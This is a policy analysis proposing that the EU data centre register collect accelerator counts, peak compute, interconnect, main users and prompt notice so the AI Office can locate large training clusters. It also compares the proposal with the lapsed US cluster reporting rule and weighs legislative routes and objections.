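An AI developer that rents part of a colocation building can go unnoticed because the building's operator reports neither its tenants nor their accelerators. Five additions to the European database would close most of this gap: the type and number of accelerators, their peak computing capacity, the links between them, the name of their main user, and prompt notice of large changes. Nobody seems to have proposed adding this set. The Commission has considered a much less detailed version for a different purpose, and the United States briefly had a similar rule for its largest clusters.

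Operators would not have to report which models are trained in their data centres, because the AI Act already requires providers to notify the Commission of the largest models. Officials still lack a way to link a provider to the data centres it uses.

### What each field would add

The most important fields to add are the number and type of accelerators. At present an official can only infer that a hall contains GPUs, for instance from an unusually low server capacity for its power. With a reported count, officials would not have to infer this, and they could compare the count with suppliers' sales records and the site's power. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 MW, so a report of that many in a 3 MW hall must contain an error.

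The form would have to define what to count, because a product name such as GB200 can cover more than one chip. Operators could avoid confusion by giving the manufacturer's part number and the number of chips.

The database could then calculate peak capacity itself, as it already does with PUE:

peak capacity = number of chips × peak speed per chip, added up over all types

The rule must specify the number format used to measure chip speed, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The calculations here use 16-bit speeds. The Commission could keep a table of declared speeds for most products, but companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, would have to supply the speeds themselves.

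The links between accelerators determine whether they can train one model together. Ten thousand chips on a single fast network can share a training run, while the same chips in fifty separate groups of 200 are better suited to answering users' requests. The most useful field would therefore record the size of the largest linked group and the speed of its links. It wouldn't prove that a site trains models, because companies often buy the same networked servers for training and for answering requests. If operators also had to list other data centres on the same network, officials could tell when halls that report separately belong to one campus.

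The main user is harder to define. The European Commission's 2024 Regulation already defines "colocation customer" and "co-hosting customer", although neither is required to report anything. If a cloud company puts its machines in a colocation building and rents them to a developer, the cloud company is a colocation customer, but the developer fits neither definition. A new rule could instead cover any company entitled to use a large number of accelerators for more than a month. It would also have to override the current mechanism that lets tenants pass on their figures anonymously.

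If the register listed the users of large clusters, the AI Office could compare them with the providers that have notified it of a model. A company with 30,000 accelerators and no notified model may be using them for a legitimate purpose, such as inference, but the AI Office would know which company to ask.

To avoid the delay in yearly reports, operators could have 30 days to tell the Commission when a site crosses the threshold, its capacity changes by half, or its main user changes. At Sines, a notice of the new AI chips would have arrived about a year before the operator's yearly report.

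The table shows the result for the 40 MW colocation building from the earlier example, where one tenant has 5 MW of H100s.

| Addition | Entry for the building |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 3,570 H100s |
| Peak capacity | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second |
| Largest linked group | 3,570 chips, with the speed of their links |
| Main user | The tenant's name |
| Prompt notice | Within 30 days of the machines entering service |

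The Commission would also need to keep the municipality code for these sites, which its March 2026 draft drops.

### The American rule and a European threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a very high threshold for reporting computing clusters. It covered groups of machines in a single data centre, networked at more than 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The cluster rule did not require them to list chip types or name their customers.

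The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of companies in 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, which would also have covered clusters that companies planned to acquire within six months. The proposal raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began.

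In H100s, the American threshold works out as

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = about 101,000 chips,

which need about 142 MW of IT power at 1.4 kW each. The order didn't specify a number format. Counted at the H100's 8-bit speed, the threshold falls to about 50,500 chips and 71 MW.

This threshold would be too high for Europe. Sines has the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s, a third of the threshold. Mistral's chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel would also fall short, with a peak of 4 × 10¹⁹ or 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, depending on how one reads NVIDIA's count. Even an EU "AI gigafactory" of the minimum size, 100,000 H100 equivalents, would just miss the threshold at 16-bit speeds.

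A European threshold could start from the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 1.4 kW per H100, 2 kW per B200 and 40% utilisation.

| Peak capacity (operations per second) | H100s | IT power with H100s | B200s | IT power with B200s | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1,010 | 1.4 MW | 440 | 0.9 MW | 289 days |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3,030 | 4.2 MW | 1,330 | 2.7 MW | 96 days |
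| 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | 14 MW | 4,440 | 8.9 MW | 29 days |
| 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 142 MW | 44,400 | 89 MW | 2.9 days |

A threshold of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second seems about right, because a cluster of that size can reach the AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ operations in roughly three months. It would also cover some university computers and many inference sites, which is unavoidable when the same machines do both training and inference. The 500 kW reporting threshold could stay the same, since even a B200 cluster at this level needs more than five times as much power.

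The figure would soon become outdated because, as chips improve, more clusters will pass it and a 10²⁵ FLOP model will be less remarkable. The law should therefore let the Commission raise the figure. The American order gave the Commerce Department a similar power to update the order's technical conditions.

### Letting the AI Office use the existing reports

The quickest step is to share the existing reports with the AI Office, which requires no new fields. Article 5(4) of the 2024 Regulation gives the Commission, which includes the AI Office, access to every report and doesn't restrict that access to the energy department. The confidentiality clause is not an obvious obstacle, because sharing the reports between two departments that are both bound to secrecy reveals nothing to outsiders.

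The purpose of the data is a bigger problem. Article 1 describes the fields as necessary for a scheme that rates the sustainability of data centres. A recital more broadly mentions "evidence-based planning and decision making" by the member states and the Commission. An AI Office lawyer could rely on those words, but they appear in an energy law, next to a list that includes cooling and waste heat.

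Operators could also base an objection on Article 5(6), which expressly allows the reuse of aggregated data for European statistics. They might argue that this provision would be unnecessary if the Commission could already reuse individual reports for any purpose. The AI Office could answer that EU competition law explicitly bars officials from using information for a purpose other than the one for which they collected it, while the 2024 Regulation has no such rule.

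The AI Office can probably read the reports to decide where to look, but basing a penalty on them would be unwise. It could use a report as a lead and then request information from the model's provider under the AI Act. That power wouldn't help with an unidentified tenant, because the landlord is not a model provider and the AI Office wouldn't yet know which provider to ask.

The two departments could agree on written terms for access within months. The AI Office would then get names, power and energy use, which are enough to rule out many small sites, but it would still have no information about accelerators.

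### Adding fields by delegated act

The Commission can change the form by a delegated act, as it did in the 2026 Regulation, but any new field must help to rate the sustainability of data centres. This is because Article 33(3) of the Energy Efficiency Directive allows the Commission to set up a scheme for such ratings, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. According to the Commission's memorandum on the 2024 Regulation, the scheme should allow comparisons between data centres and encourage designs that use less energy and water.

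| Addition | Use in a sustainability rating | Could a delegated act add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator type and number | Shows which machines turn the electricity into computing | Probably |
| Peak computing capacity | Allows a figure for computing per unit of power | Probably |
| Links between accelerators | Very little | Doubtful |
| Main user | None, since the rating is for the building | Very unlikely |
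| Prompt notice | None, since the label is yearly | Very unlikely |

There is an environmental case for the first two. PUE measures the efficiency of the building but not of the computers inside it. The Uptime Institute has criticised the draft label for this reason. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 9.8 GWh on H100s and 6.2 GWh on B200s. Two sites with the same PUE could therefore do the same work and get the same grade, even though one used 58% more electricity.

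One possible indicator is peak capacity divided by the nominal power of the accelerators and their supporting equipment. The ratio is about 0.7 trillion operations per second per watt for the H100 and about 1.1 trillion for the B200. Even if operators reported only this ratio, an official could multiply it by the equipment's nominal power to recover the peak capacity. For example, a hall with 20 MW of H100s and a ratio of 0.7 trillion has a peak capacity of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

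Peak speed is a rather poor measure of environmental performance, though, because an idle chip has the same peak as a busy one. The Commission might well prefer an indicator based on how much the machines are used. That would be better for the environment and might not require an accelerator count.

The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would require the Commission to carry out a review by 31 March 2029. The Commission would have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, indicators for the energy performance of IT equipment and partial certification or auditing of the reports. According to Linklaters, the July draft kept both topics but set an earlier deadline of 31 December 2028. If the Commission amended the rules in early 2029 and neither the Parliament nor the Council objected, operators could count their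 accelerators on 31 December 2029 and report them in May 2030.

Auditing could matter as much as the indicator. An auditor can check a reported number of chips against invoices and by inspecting the data hall, which is much easier than verifying a year's water use afterwards.

One change in the March draft could undermine an accelerator field. The 2024 Regulation let colocation operators submit partial data on servers and storage only in the first two reporting periods. The draft removes that time limit, so they could submit partial data indefinitely if they state what share of the computer room floor the data cover. If the Commission extended this exception to accelerators, an operator could leave out the part of the building used for AI. In the earlier example, the AI tenant has only 400 of the 16,000 square metres, so a report covering 97.5% of the floor could omit all of its chips.

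The Commission would also have to be honest about its motive. EU courts can annul a measure if an institution used a power for a purpose other than the one for which it was granted. If the Commission justified a field as an energy indicator but described it in internal papers as a way to find AI training sites, operators could easily challenge it on this ground.

### Minimum performance standards

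New legislation could include all five additions, because the Parliament and the Council can create powers that the Commission doesn't have now. The next proposal on data centres, for minimum performance standards, is planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy. The public consultation is open until 14 December 2026. *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the Commission is still gathering evidence and hasn't decided what form a proposal should take, so anyone who wants it to include AI fields can still ask for them.

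The European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, a page on the supporting study, describes a future regulation that would improve energy efficiency and sustainability and contribute to the EU's climate objectives. The researchers are building on the first two reporting cycles and must avoid duplicating existing measures. Their study started in late January 2026 and should take about 24 months, so it may finish more than half a year after the planned proposal.

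A hall of densely packed, liquid-cooled accelerators may be able to meet a stricter PUE limit than a mixed colocation building. If legislators wanted different limits for the two, they would need to know which sites were which. This would justify collecting the type and number of accelerators, and perhaps auditing them, but not naming the main user.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

A duty to report AI clusters would fit better in the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) than in an energy law. The proposal, dated 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. The duty would fit better there because the proposal is based on the EU's powers over the internal market and industrial policy, and the AI Act also relies mainly on the internal market power. The Commission's digital department,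 which houses the AI Office, led the work on the proposal.

As proposed, the Act has two links to the subject, and neither creates a register of AI facilities.

Article 11 covers "acceleration zones", where governments would speed up permits for data centres. Member states that set sustainability requirements in these zones would have to use the indicators in Annex II, points (a) to (n), of the 2024 Regulation. These include installed IT power, energy and water, but not server and storage capacity. The article reuses the indicators' definitions but doesn't give anyone new access to the reports.

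Article 15 comes closer. It requires the Commission to monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for data centres and the gap between the two, but it doesn't require operators to report anything for this purpose. An amendment could add a second paragraph that sets out the five fields and the threshold, and requires both data centre operators and the owners of the machines to report.

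The Commission would learn about some hardware in other ways. Under Article 14, it could designate data centres as "strategic projects". One of the criteria is the use of chips designed or made in the EU, and applicants would have to provide evidence that they met their chosen criteria. Article 9 would reserve public computing capacity for selected projects on frontier AI, so officials would know who was using those machines. Both routes depend on companies applying for the status or the capacity, and a developer that wants to avoid detection would not apply.

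The official idea closest to an AI register is PM7, a measure in the second part of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for the Act. Under PM7, the Commission would set targets for data centre capacity and monitor progress. It would use data collected under the Energy Efficiency Directive and ask operators for supplementary information, "notably covering capacity in MW or FLOP". The report estimates that this would take about one day a year for each operator and 15 days for each national authority that checks the data.

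PM7 was meant to guide investment in capacity. The survey would have been voluntary and would not have covered chip types, links or users. Its capacity question would be of limited use if operators could answer in megawatts, because the database already has that figure. The proposed Act keeps the Commission's monitoring task in Article 15 but omits the survey.

Other proposals for similar registers, such as the worldwide chip registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, start from chip makers and sales. They would work well alongside a European record of sites, but they were not designed as additions to the energy database.

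In the first part of its assessment, the European Commission acknowledges that the AI Act does not address computing. The remark concerns the lack of EU measures to promote European cloud and AI services and secure their supply. The Commission also defines AI computing services as resources for running AI systems (inference), so it was not referring to oversight of training.

Industry would probably resist an amendment. DCNN's *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans* reports that the European Data Centre Association likes the link to existing energy reporting because it could avoid additional administrative burdens. Five new fields would add such burdens, though operators might prefer one coordinated system to separate requests from several authorities.

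The Parliament, the Council and the Commission have agreed to finish negotiations on the Act by the end of 2027, and the assessment gives early 2029 as the inferred date of entry into force. An AI reporting duty that began then might produce its first yearly figures in 2030, about the same time as a delegated act following the 2028 review. Unlike a delegated act, legislation could also require disclosure of the main user and prompt notice.

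### Objections and replies

A file with the location, hardware and main user of every large AI cluster in Europe would interest spies and saboteurs, who could use it to choose targets. Hiding addresses achieves little, because satellite researchers and journalists have already mapped many of the buildings. But the file could also help an intruder find out which floor of an ordinary colocation building holds a developer's most valuable model, which those researchers and journalists don't know.

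The Commission could keep the AI fields in a separate system, open only to a small number of AI Office staff and officials in the host country, and leave them off the public label. A separate confidentiality rule would also make it easier to release water and energy figures, since nobody could argue that releasing them would reveal information about the chips. A leak would still be possible, which is a good reason to collect only what officials will use.

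**Trade secrets.** An exact chip count shows competitors how much computing a company can sell or use, though some companies announce their counts to attract customers and investors. Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret, so the main user's identity is the most sensitive of the five additions. Officials already handle comparable secrets in merger cases and under the AI Act, which answers the objection to confidential reporting. Secrecy would still be a reasonable argument against publishing the main users' names.

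Adding AI facilities to the register could make environmental reporting less honest, which may be the most serious objection for energy officials. Many operators already withhold figures or don't report at all, and some would report even less if they came to see the database as a tool for policing AI. An operator that wanted to hide 10 MW of accelerators would also have to falsify its power and energy figures, because the true figures would reveal that equipment was missing from its report. The damage would be concentrated at large sites, which matter most for the energy statistics.

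The best reply is to collect the AI data on a separate form, under a separate law with its own penalties, and link it to the energy report through a common site number. Operators of ordinary data centres would notice no change. Grid companies' meter readings could provide an independent check on reported power. The case for a separate form counts against the delegated-act route, which would add the accelerator fields to the energy form.

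A developer could split a training run between sites to stay below a threshold of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s, and putting 1,625 in each of two buildings would keep both below the threshold. The American order had the same weakness, because it counted machines in a single data centre. A European rule could instead count all the accelerators that one user controls in the EU, across all operators. No single operator can calculate that total, so the user would have to report it. A developer could still conceal its control by using several companies, but it would then need false ownership papers as well as extra buildings.

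Military clusters are exempt from reporting to the database, and adding AI fields wouldn't change that. EU governments are unlikely to give up the exemption, since the treaties leave national security to them and the AI Act also excludes military systems. The limits of the exemption matter more for commercial sites. The March draft exempts a data centre that is "used for" supporting defence and civil protection or that provides its services exclusively for that aim. A company with one military customer might try to rely on the first condition alone, so a law that adds AI fields should make clear that "exclusively" applies to both. It could also require exempt sites to file a notice without figures, so that officials could at least count them.

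**Training outside the EU.** A company that dislikes the rule can train its models in the United States or the Gulf. Most of the largest AI sites are already outside the EU, so even a perfect European register would cover only a small part of the world's AI computing. The AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market wherever they were trained, but a data centre abroad would be outside the register's reach. The extra form alone seems unlikely to drive many companies away, because electricity prices, grid connections and access to chips affect their costs far more. Some might leave to avoid naming their customers, and the Commission will take that risk seriously because it wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity.

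The reporting estimate of one day a year was for a voluntary survey. Compulsory fields would take longer, especially in colocation buildings, where operators may have to change contracts before they can ask tenants for the data. If the work took ten days a year at each of the 272 sites that reported more than 2 MW in the first round, the total would be 2,720 days, or a year's work for about twelve people across the EU. Many of those sites have few accelerators and would only need to confirm that they are below the threshold. A cluster at the threshold, with 4.2 MW of H100s, would cost about $160 million at Epoch AI's typical price, so ten days of paperwork would hardly affect its owner's budget.
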